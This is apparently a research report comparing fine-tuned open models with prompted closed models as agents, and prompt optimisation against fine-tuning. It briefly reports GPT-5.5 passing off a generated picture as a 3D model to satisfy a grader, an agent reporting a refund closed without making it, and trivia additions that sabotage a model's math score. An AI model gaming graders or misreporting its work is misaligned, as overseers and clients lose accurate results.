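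Tests that compare an agent's actions with a recorded demonstration penalise sensible actions that the demonstrator didn't take. *ScribeAgent* (2024) gives examples from Mind2Web, where the scoring marks an agent wrong for choosing an element that does the same thing as the recorded one. AndroidControl's scoring is more lenient, since it accepts any click within the right element, but it still can't reward a different route or a corrected mistake. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from the same annotators probably skews the comparison in the tuned model's favour, because it picks up their habits and the prompted model doesn't.

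Suppose model A picks the recorded action on 90% of steps and model B on 75%, so A scores higher on the recorded test. Each of A's misses is a real mistake that it never repairs. Most of B's other choices work equally well, and only 2.5% of its steps end in a mistake it can't repair. On a live site, A would complete 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of ten-step tasks and B would complete 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 78%.

Step scores can be much higher than task scores. The tuned Flan-T5 that got 52.0% of Mind2Web's cross-task steps right completed only 5.2% of the tasks, and GPT-4 completed one of the 50 it was tested on. In AndroidControl, the tuned model got around two thirds of high-level steps right but completed only 21.3% of five-step tasks and 7.6% of six-step ones.

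Websites used in live tests change, block automated visitors and sell out of things. Before testing Fara-7B on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, Awadallah and colleagues removed about 48 tasks that had become impossible and gave about 50 others new dates. Live tests also need a judge, usually another language model. The automatic judge gave Fara-7B a score of 73.5%, but when the browser company Browserbase had people check the results, the score was 62%. Scores for the other models fell too. A score of 75% on a live test last year may not be comparable to 75% this year.

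### Live websites in 2025 and 2026

Fara-7B, which Microsoft released in November 2025, came from the training on Qwen2.5-VL described above. It takes in screenshots and the page's address, and outputs clicks as coordinates. Microsoft trained it by SFT on 145,603 trajectories from a team of prompted models that used accessibility trees. Each trajectory cost about $1 to produce and check. At that price, the two million demonstrations in the AndroidControl estimate would cost about $2 million, and the 150 million for new apps about $150 million.

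On WebVoyager, Fara-7B scored higher than prompted GPT-4o (65.1%) and OpenAI's computer-use model (70.9%), but far lower than prompted GPT-5 (90.6%). It cost 2.5 cents per task, compared with about 32 cents for GPT-5.

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built the successors by training the open models Qwen3.5-4B, 9B and 27B on trajectories from a single teacher, GPT-5.4. They kept only trajectories that passed automatic checks for correctness, efficiency and asking the user before irreversible steps. The weights have been public since 22 July 2026. The table gives success rates on three live tests. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites, and WebTailBench covers less common jobs such as house-hunting and comparing prices between shops.

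| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5 | 34.1 | 24.1 |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6 | 63.4 | 32.3 |
| Fara1.5-27B | 89.3 | 72.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5, prompted, with numbered boxes | 90.6 | 57.7 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted (the teacher) | 93.4 | 83.4 | 57.4 |

Awadallah and colleagues averaged three runs for each Fara model and tested OpenAI's models in April and May 2026. On Online-Mind2Web, Fara1.5-27B beat GPT-5 by almost 15 points and beat the published scores for OpenAI's Operator (58.3%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (57.3%). But GPT-5.4 leads Fara1.5-27B by 11 points on Online-Mind2Web and by 17 on WebTailBench, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness may explain part of GPT-5.4's large lead over GPT-5, since GPT-5 worked with numbered boxes, while GPT-5.4 used tools like Fara's.

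The test conditions slightly complicate the comparison. Fara1.5 can stop to ask the user a question, but no user was present, so the harness sent a stock reply telling it to continue without inventing details. The researchers removed that option from the prompted models. They also changed WebTailBench's judge and refreshed 270 of its tasks for version 1.5. Fara-7B scored 38.4% on the original benchmark and 24.1% on the new version.

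The table has no row for Qwen before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning helped. The closest evidence is on Microsoft's release page for *Fara1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues), which gives results on four WebVoyager websites. Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.4% after training on a small amount of unrelated data, and the full Fara1.5-9B scored 89.8%. Training on simulated copies of the four sites raised the score to 83.4%, which is most of that improvement.

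The team also built six simulated websites, including an email client and a calendar, for tasks that need a login and can't be practised safely on the real web. On new tasks on these sites, Fara-7B averaged 18.8%, because its training included no sites of this kind. Fara1.5-9B, which had trained on them, averaged 71.8%, and its teacher, GPT-5.4, averaged 79.4%. Fara1.5-9B was therefore 8 points behind GPT-5.4 on sites it had trained on, compared with 20 points on Online-Mind2Web and 25 on WebTailBench. AndroidControl showed the same pattern two years earlier, with training helping most on familiar screens. GPT-5.4 might have led by more if the team had not barred it from writing complicated web addresses to skip steps, a shortcut that is hard for small models to copy.

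### Desktop computers

The usual test for desktop work is OSWorld. It gives the agent a Linux machine and 361 tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and a program checks the results. WebArena is a similar test that uses websites the tester hosts. Epoch AI reports that OSWorld's tasks are simple and that the test has changed over time, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, the biggest change came in July 2025, when the developers repaired faulty tasks and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified.

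The next table uses officially checked results from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* and covers only models that work from the screen without extra code tools. "Specialised" is the leaderboard's label for a model trained mainly for computer use.

| Date | Best specialised model | Best closed general model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenCUA-32B, 34.8 | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9 |
| October 2025 | DeepMiner-Mano-72B, 53.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9 |
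| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.1 |
| August 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0 |

H Company makes open-weight models for computer use, and its Holo3 led this table for a few months in 2026 while using about 3 billion active parameters per token. Holo3's lead over the strongest closed models was smaller than the table suggests, since the official list omits GPT-5.4, which scored 75% according to Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*. Most entries also come from a single run. General open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 73.1% in April, are close behind without any training by the user.

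Buyers should also check whether the model that earned a score is the one they can download. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max now ranks first on Steel.dev's OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, and Alibaba has released weights under a similar name. But the released model handles only text, so nobody can download the version that operated the desktop.

A specialised model that does well on OSWorld may not do well on other desktop tests. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an open model trained to operate screens, scored 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified, ahead of the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B at 41.8%. On OpenComputer, a newer test, GUI-Owl scored 5.7% and Qwen 7.8%, according to Wizwand's *Computer Use on OpenComputer*. GPT-5.4 fell only from 75% on OSWorld-Verified to 68.3% on OpenComputer. Wizwand collects these scores from other sources. The two small models' OpenComputer scores are too close to rank them, but GUI-Owl's lead disappeared,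 perhaps because its training fitted OSWorld's kind of task too closely.

The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. One asks the agent to file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, while a new email changes what it has to do. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks within 500 steps, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents handled individual clicks well but lost track of requirements, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checking their work. These are mostly failures of planning and memory, which grounding practice does little to fix.

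The longer tasks also separate the models more. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus is only 10 points behind Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, but it completed 2.8% of the new tasks, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page. The best result for a specialist model comes from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, where the company's own browsing model, Navigator n2, earned 45.5% in partial credit within 150 steps, against 46.7% for GPT-5.5. Partial credit is much easier to earn than a finished task. In its 500-step run, Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% in partial credit but completed only a fifth of the tasks.

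## On which tasks do prompted closed models keep their lead?

Prompted closed models keep a clear lead on work that is long, varied or loosely specified, where no training set resembles the next task. Examples include the long desktop jobs in OSWorld 2.0, business software tasks and freelance projects. Most studies of such work compare closed models with open ones not trained for the task, so they can't show whether training would close the gap.

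### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He used scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and found when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

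The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is now. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar calculation. In June, the open GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed models had already moved well past that level.

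Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) expresses the lag in terms of task length. It uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and reports a "50% time horizon" for each one. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half of the time. Mozilla fitted trends to these horizons and estimated in September that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. In its fit, the closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so at any one time they can handle tasks

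2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. If the closed horizon is 12 hours, the open one is about 7.

The estimate rests on little data for open models. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which runs to May 2026, lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Progress has also sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months would mean that closed models can handle tasks 2.3 times as long as open models can.

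The lag may be shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that it moves in cycles. In each cycle, they say, a closed lab finds a new method and jumps ahead, then other labs work out how to copy it. By their measurements, open models have caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous era.

The lag also depends on the kind of work. It is six to seven months on computer-security tasks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In Mozilla's collection of scores, mostly from the companies that make the models, Kimi K3 is half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points, which means that graders should prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap is also large in finding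 several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scores 41%.

### Business software

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested four closed models and two open ones, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, without training any of them for the tasks. The 729 tasks covered three business systems: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software projects, and ERPNext for orders and accounts. Each model attempted the tasks in three setups: with a fixed set of tools, with a web browser, and with a terminal in which it wrote its own requests to the system. A program checked the records at the end of each task. The table shows the success rate and the average cost per task.

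| Model | Fixed tools | Web browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 31.9% ($0.03) | 34.8% ($0.21) | 54.5% ($0.06) |
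| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 23.4% ($0.01) | 25.0% ($0.20) | 46.1% ($0.04) |

The gap between Qwen and the best closed model is 7 points with fixed tools, 24 in the terminal and 45 in the browser. Bechard and colleagues suggest that ready-made tools help weaker models by sparing them the work of finding the right request. That is probably part of the reason, but the tools also limited the strong models. The toolset couldn't handle 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, so no model could complete those tasks with it.

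The open models cost far less per task than Claude, but not much less than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dividing cost by success rate gives about 12 cents per completed terminal task for Gemini, 11 for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. Gemini therefore costs nearly the same per completed task and leaves far fewer failed tasks for someone to fix.

Unfamiliarity with the software doesn't clearly explain the gap. ERPNext is the least common of the three systems, and Sonnet 4.6 gained the most there from saving notes between tasks. But in the terminal, Qwen trailed Gemini by 18 points on both ERPNext and GitLab, and by 29 on ServiceNow. Gemma, however, trailed by the most on ERPNext.

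These tasks are also less varied than real office work. Bechard and colleagues describe most of them as simple, needing a handful of requests to a single system, and the ServiceNow set has 33 types of task with ten variants each. A company could train a model on such tasks because they repeat and a program can check them. Qwen would need to gain more than 24 points to pass Opus 4.6 in the terminal. That is a large gain, but AgentScaler's training added 29 points on simulated telecoms support. Closed models lead in this study when all the models are only prompted, but they might not keep that lead if the open models were fine-tuned.

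### Errors at the last step

An open model swapped into a working agent often understands the task and still fails. In *Open models as a gpt-5.4-mini replacement in the Exoskeleton agent*, Salikhov (2026) had built an agent around OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini for BitGN's ECOM1, a test with 100 tasks in a simulated online shop, including refunds, checkouts, stock counts and fraud checks. To pass, the agent has to reach the right outcome, cite the right records and give its answer in the exact format requested. Salikhov ran the same agent with ten open models, most of them at least three times.

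GPT-5.4-mini, with the cheaper GPT-5.4-nano used for minor jobs, averaged 90.7% at $1.18 per run. The best open model, Kimi K2.7, averaged 86.8% at $2.78. GLM 5.1 scored 85.4% but cost nearly $11, because its provider listed no discount for text the agent resends at every step. MiniMax M3 scored 82.5% for about the same price as the OpenAI pair, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 55.3%.

In most failed attempts, the open model had found the right records and read the right policy before going wrong. Mistral Large 3 reported a refund as closed without changing the refund record. GLM 5.1 identified the customer's basket and the product to add, then replied that the request wasn't supported. MiniMax M3 used up its 15 steps looking for one noise figure in a product file. Nemotron 3 Super submitted the words "Exact final answer" as its answer. Several models wrote "nein" where the task required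 a fixed code for no. When Salikhov raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit from 8 steps to 15, its score rose only from 60.8% to 62.1%, while its cost rose from $2.60 to $3.89.

The harness accounts for part of the gap. Salikhov wrote its checks to catch GPT-5.4-mini's typical mistakes, and he thinks adapting them to another model could bring that model to the same level. Some failures came from the companies hosting the models, including 24 tasks that Gemma 4 lost in one run to garbled tool requests. But GPT-5.4-mini is a small closed model, so these scores don't show how far the open models trail the best closed ones.

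Training could probably fix much of this, because SFT is good at teaching output formats and when to stop. Kimi's main weakness, failing to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, is harder to train away. For example, when a customer asked for the product code of an air compressor without accessories, Kimi picked one of several matching versions instead of asking which one the customer wanted. To fix this, a training set needs both requests that call for a question and requests that don't, and a team has to know in advance what its customers will leave out. Training can also hurt, as AgentScaler's did when it made its models worse at questioning faulty requests.

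### Projects that take people days

Closed models have improved very fast on long tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks. Results are much weaker on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

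Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring remade with a different stone. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

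The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score at 15.8%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

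The Center for AI Safety's index lists no open-weight models, so it doesn't directly measure the gap between open and closed models. Amazon Ergo is level with Fable 5 on Raschka's index. As a rough guess, if it also matched Fable 5 on freelance projects, it would complete about 16% of them, compared with 41% for Fable 5.2. A general index may not predict freelance work that well, but the example shows how large a gap a six-month lag can leave when the best models are improving this quickly.

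On the Remote Labor Index, models' success rates don't fall as the time a person would need rises. METR's method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models, and that holds for its software tasks. But on the index, models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, and fail at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that even these projects are well defined and largely self-contained, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is.

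### Why training is harder here

**There are few examples to learn from.** A shop's refund agent can collect thousands of similar trajectories in a month. The Remote Labor Index has about ten projects per field, and training on a ring design project helps little with floor plans. Even a teacher model as good as Fable 5.2 would produce only about a hundred successful trajectories from all 240 projects, while Raoof and colleagues used 10,000 in each of their main data experiments.

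**The reward is slow or unclear.** Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. On the Remote Labor Index, an attempt can take up to 24 hours, and people then have to judge the result. They would have 1,920 results to judge after a single round of GRPO with eight attempts at each project.

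The Center for AI Safety built a model to judge projects in place of people. It opened the files in real applications and was tuned to agree with human scores for earlier models. It passed far too many of the newer models' projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which is good enough for tracking progress but not for training, because RFT would push the model towards tricks that fool the judge. GPT-5.5 had already found one such trick without being trained against this judge. For a bathroom redesign, it delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures.

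**A model gets most of its breadth from its original training**, which no ordinary company can repeat. One freelance project may need drawing software, arithmetic, an eye for layout and a careful reading of the client's brief, and the next needs a different mixture. Cursor did train an open model for fairly varied work, but with far more computation than most companies can afford. For everyone else, switching to a newer open model will often help more than training the old one, as it would have in Raoof and colleagues' tests.

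Closed models also keep improving while a team fine-tunes an open one. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the closed models' time horizon will grow by a factor of about 1.8 during three months of data collection and training.

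## Can better prompting do what fine-tuning does?

Better prompting can do a good part of what fine-tuning does. Many published gains from fine-tuning look large partly because the baseline was a bare instruction, and a more careful prompt would have closed some of the gap. Prompting does worse when the model lacks a skill, or when the job depends on a large private system that takes a long time to explain. Several studies got their best scores by combining the two methods.

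### What a weak prompt can hide

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the open model Qwen 2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a mug and putting it away. With plain instructions, the model completed 29.9% of the tasks. After SFT with LoRA, it completed 94.1%, a gain of 64 points. But the untrained model completed 83.6% when its prompt also contained records of past attempts at similar tasks. Training gained 10.5 points over that prompt, which is the relevant comparison for a company choosing between training the model and improving the prompt.

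A weak prompt also lowers the closed model's score, which makes fine-tuning look more effective than it is. In the AndroidControl phone tests, adding five worked examples to Gemini 1.5 Pro's prompt cut the tuned model's lead from 47 points to 30 on high-level instructions.

### Four ways to adapt an agent without training it

The simplest approach is few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt. But full trajectories are long, and the model has to read the same ones whether or not they resemble the current task.

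**Retrieved documents** address that problem. Software searches the shop's policies for passages related to the customer's message and adds only those to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

The software can search **past trajectories** in the same way. For example, when a customer gives an order number with a missing digit, it finds an earlier case where the agent ran into that error and recovered.

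With **automatic prompt optimisation**, a program rewrites the instructions, tests each version on sample cases and keeps the ones that score better. Like reinforcement learning, this method needs a way to score attempts, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so it also works on closed models.

### Retrieving past attempts

Ferraz and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between retrieving trajectories and training. An encoder turns each stored task into a list of numbers, and similar tasks get similar numbers. When a new task arrives, the software finds the two most similar stored tasks and adds their full trajectories to the prompt.

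The standard ALFWorld test was too similar to the benchmark's training data, so the researchers split the tasks by type. They trained only on types they labelled easy, then tested on new tasks of those types and on the hard types. They did the same in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen 2.5-7B completed.

| Method | ALFWorld, easy types | ALFWorld, unseen hard types | ScienceWorld, easy types | ScienceWorld, unseen hard types |
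|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with retrieved trajectories | 81.6 | 70.5 | 16.5 | 6.2 |
| SFT alone | 86.3 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| SFT, with retrieval added at test time | 89.0 | 70.5 | 25.9 | 23.4 |
| SFT on examples that include retrieved trajectories | 84.9 | 90.2 | 38.8 | 29.7 |

On ALFWorld's unseen types, prompting with retrieval beat SFT by 49 points, but the comparison was unequal because the retrieval library included demonstrations of these hard types and the SFT data didn't. On the standard split, where the training data covered every type, SFT won by 94.1% to 83.6%. Still, the unequal comparison resembles what happens when a company adds a new kind of case. It can add a few demonstrations to a library the same day, whereas a fine-tuned model needs another round of training.

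The library does have to contain the right cases. Ministral 3-8B, another open model, scored 0% on the hard ALFWorld types with plain instructions, 11.5% with two retrieved trajectories of easy types, and 47.0% with two of the hard types.

Training with retrieval did best on the unseen task types in both environments. The model learned to use the examples in its prompt, and this skill carried over to tasks it hadn't trained on. On ScienceWorld's hard task types, retrieval and SFT were each nearly useless alone but reached 23.4% together, and training with retrieved examples raised that to 29.7%. The last gain is only about four tasks out of 64, so it could be chance. The larger pattern held for three of the four models, but the smallest, Gemma 3-4B, gained nothing on those tasks. Ferraz and colleagues tested no closed models, so the study compares only ways of adapting open ones.

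### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

The best-known prompt optimiser is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, presented as a rival to reinforcement learning. It starts from a simple prompt and two sets of sample tasks, one for learning and one for validation, and then repeats a loop:

1. **Choose a prompt from the pool.** At first the pool holds only the starting prompt.
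2. **Run the agent** with that prompt on a few of the learning tasks and save the trajectories. A scoring program returns a number for each attempt and, where possible, an explanation, such as an error message or a list of unmet requirements.
3. **Reflect on the results.** A language model reads the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and the explanations. It works out in words what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
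4. **Test the revision** on the same few tasks. If the average score doesn't improve, GEPA discards it.
5. **Add a successful revision to the pool** after scoring it on every validation task.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation tasks. If an agent uses several prompts, such as one for searching and one for answering, GEPA revises them one at a time.

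The pool is there to keep the search from getting stuck. Suppose that, of ten validation cases, prompt A handles the six with faulty order numbers and prompt B handles the four about warranties. An optimiser that always revised the best prompt would work only on A and might never learn about warranties. GEPA keeps any prompt that has the top score on at least one case, unless another prompt matches or beats it on every case. It then picks a prompt to revise at random, in proportion to the number of cases each prompt leads, so it would revise A 60% of the time and B 40%.

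On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt. The benefit may not be general. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) reports little difference between GEPA with and without the varied pool, and its method leaves the pool out.

Reflection can get more information from one attempt than GRPO does. If the refund fails because the order number is a digit short, the attempt earns a reward of 0 under GRPO, and finding the cause takes many more attempts. The reflecting model can read the error message and add a line to the prompt about checking order numbers.

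### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues ran both GRPO and GEPA on the open model Qwen3 8B, giving GRPO 24,000 attempts per task and GEPA far fewer. HotpotQA requires the agent to search for several facts and combine them, IFBench tests following precise instructions, HoVer tests checking claims against sources, and PUPA tests getting help from another model without leaking private details. The other two are mathematics tests.

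| Task | Starting prompt | After GRPO | After GEPA | GEPA's lead | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 19.0 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 2.7 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 13.7 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 5.2 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | −6.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 0.7 | 1,839 |
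| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 5.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, and most of its average lead came from HotpotQA and HoVer. GRPO was clearly better on AIME, a set of competition math problems. These problems are hard because of the mathematics, and instructions can't supply much mathematical ability.

The paper's headline claim is that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 attempts GEPA took to find its best prompt. Counting all its attempts, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO.

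GRPO may also have had too little training to be a strong baseline. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects often use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, and 24,000 attempts raised the HotpotQA score by only one point. They used LoRA for the main comparison, though training all the weights gave a similar result. So the experiment shows that prompt optimisation gains much more from a small number of attempts, but not how well either method can do with a large number.

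The starting prompts were weak. One was a single line telling the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice, such as not to rephrase the original question and to look for related people or places that the summary mentions. A competent developer would have written some of that advice at the outset, so any careful prompt would have achieved part of GEPA's gain.

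Prompt wording can also make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless-looking additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut the score from 76% to 10%, because the model began ending most of its responses with the answer placeholder instead of a number.

GEPA also raised the closed GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. The optimised Qwen scored 54.9, which was 2 points above the closed model with its starting prompt but 10 points below it with an optimised prompt. Optimising only the open model's prompt can therefore produce a misleading win.

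Databricks' *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization* contains a similar comparison, on extracting records from long business documents. The company, which sells the optimiser as part of a product and employs some of GEPA's inventors, reports that the open gpt-oss-120b with a GEPA prompt beat Claude Opus 4.1 with an unoptimised prompt by 2.2 points. Using GEPA on Opus as well raised its score by 6.4 points, which put it about 4 points ahead of the open model.

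The Databricks post also compares SFT with prompt optimisation on the same closed model, GPT-4.1, which few sources do. On part of the same test, SFT raised the model's score by 1.9 points and GEPA, a prompt optimiser, raised it by 2.1, which is nearly the same. Applying GEPA to the tuned model gave a gain of 4.8 points, so the two methods apparently fixed different mistakes.

### What later tests found

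GEPA's gains have been uneven when other researchers have tried it. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested it on two newer open models that reason before answering, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek's score fell from 81.5 to 80.9 with GEPA. For Qwen, GEPA found nothing better than the original one-line prompt and returned it unchanged. Longer handwritten prompts lowered both models' scores by about 2 points, so the original prompt scored best in this test.

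This result conflicts with the original less than it seems to. In the original test, the agent had to search for its documents, and GEPA's prompt was mostly advice on searching. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs containing the answer, so there was much less useful advice to put in a prompt.

On 250 competition mathematics problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen from 82.8% to 90.4%. Hand-written prompts gained 2 and 4 points, respectively. For DeepSeek, much of the improvement came from rules about how to write the answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. SFT also teaches output formats well, but a few lines of prompt text can replace it here.

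Prompt optimisers can also overfit. An optimiser that tries many prompts on the same validation tasks will find one that looks good by luck. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the size of this false gain as roughly

(σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation tasks, k is the number of prompts tried on all of them, and σ is how much the difference between two prompts varies from task to task. In the DeepSeek run on HotpotQA, σ was 18.1 points, n was 100 and k was 9, which gives 1.81 × 2.10 ≈ 3.8 points. The gain GEPA had found on the validation tasks was 1.3 points, and it vanished on the test. Another optimiser, SkillOpt, raised Qwen's validation score by 15.6 points on HotpotQA and lowered its test score by 3.2.

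Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, found a similar problem with an agent that ran GPT-5.5 on hard Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. GEPA raised its score from 62.5% to 70.8% on the tasks used for optimisation. When the researchers added new tasks, the optimised agent scored 54.5% on the whole set, below the original agent's 56.8%. GEPA had lengthened the prompt from 5 lines to 103, many of them lessons about particular tasks.

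The sample behind this result is tiny. The percentages are consistent with 12 tasks at first and 22 later, with two attempts at each. If so, the optimised agent fell behind by one attempt out of 44. Wang and colleagues also work for the company behind the rival optimiser that won. The bloated prompt is better evidence of overfitting than the scores.

Prompt optimization helps less when the starting prompt is already good. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) applied GEPA to hand-written instructions for a model that reviews tool requests, and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.5% on one part of the Berkeley function-calling test and from 87.6% to 90.4% on another.

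### Playbooks instead of short prompts

Optimisers that rewrite the whole prompt tend to shorten it, removing details that an agent with many tools may need. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which an agent scored 66.7% using 18,282 tokens of notes built up by an earlier method. At the next rewrite, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without notes.

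Their alternative, ACE, stores the notes as a list of short entries, each with a count of how often it helped or hurt. One language model attempts the task, another draws lessons from the trajectory, and a third turns the lessons into new entries. Ordinary software then adds the entries to the list and removes duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole list.

The researchers tested ACE on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. The open DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% with the standard prompt, 46.0% with a prompt full of worked examples, 46.4% with GEPA and 59.4% with ACE. ACE also used fewer attempts than GEPA, 357 compared with 1,434. It still averaged 57.2% when it learned without the correct answers, using only signals such as whether the code ran.

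The same approach hurt performance when feedback was poor. On a test of labelling financial documents, ACE's notes raised the score from 70.7% to 76.7% when it could check its answers as it went, but lowered it to 67.3% when it couldn't. A refund agent would avoid this problem because the payment system reports whether each refund went through. The study didn't test a fine-tuned model, so the 17-point gain from notes alone shows how weak the standard prompt was, but not how the notes compare with fine-tuning.

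### Training the weights and the prompt together

GEPA's lead author no longer presents it as a replacement for training. He is a joint first author of *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen et al., 2026), which states that prompt optimisation can't typically match the gains from updating the weights. The paper's method alternates between optimising prompts and training weights. It runs GEPA, trains the model by reinforcement learning under the evolved prompts, then runs GEPA again on the improved model.

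On a hard version of the HoVer fact-checking task, Qwen3-8B scored 10.6% with the evolved prompts alone, 11.6% with the trained weights alone and 21.2% with both. The weights had been trained alongside the prompts, so 11.6% understates what ordinary reinforcement learning can do. Tiwari and colleagues fitted curves to the training runs and estimated that ordinary reinforcement learning would level off at 17.3% and the combination at 25.0%.

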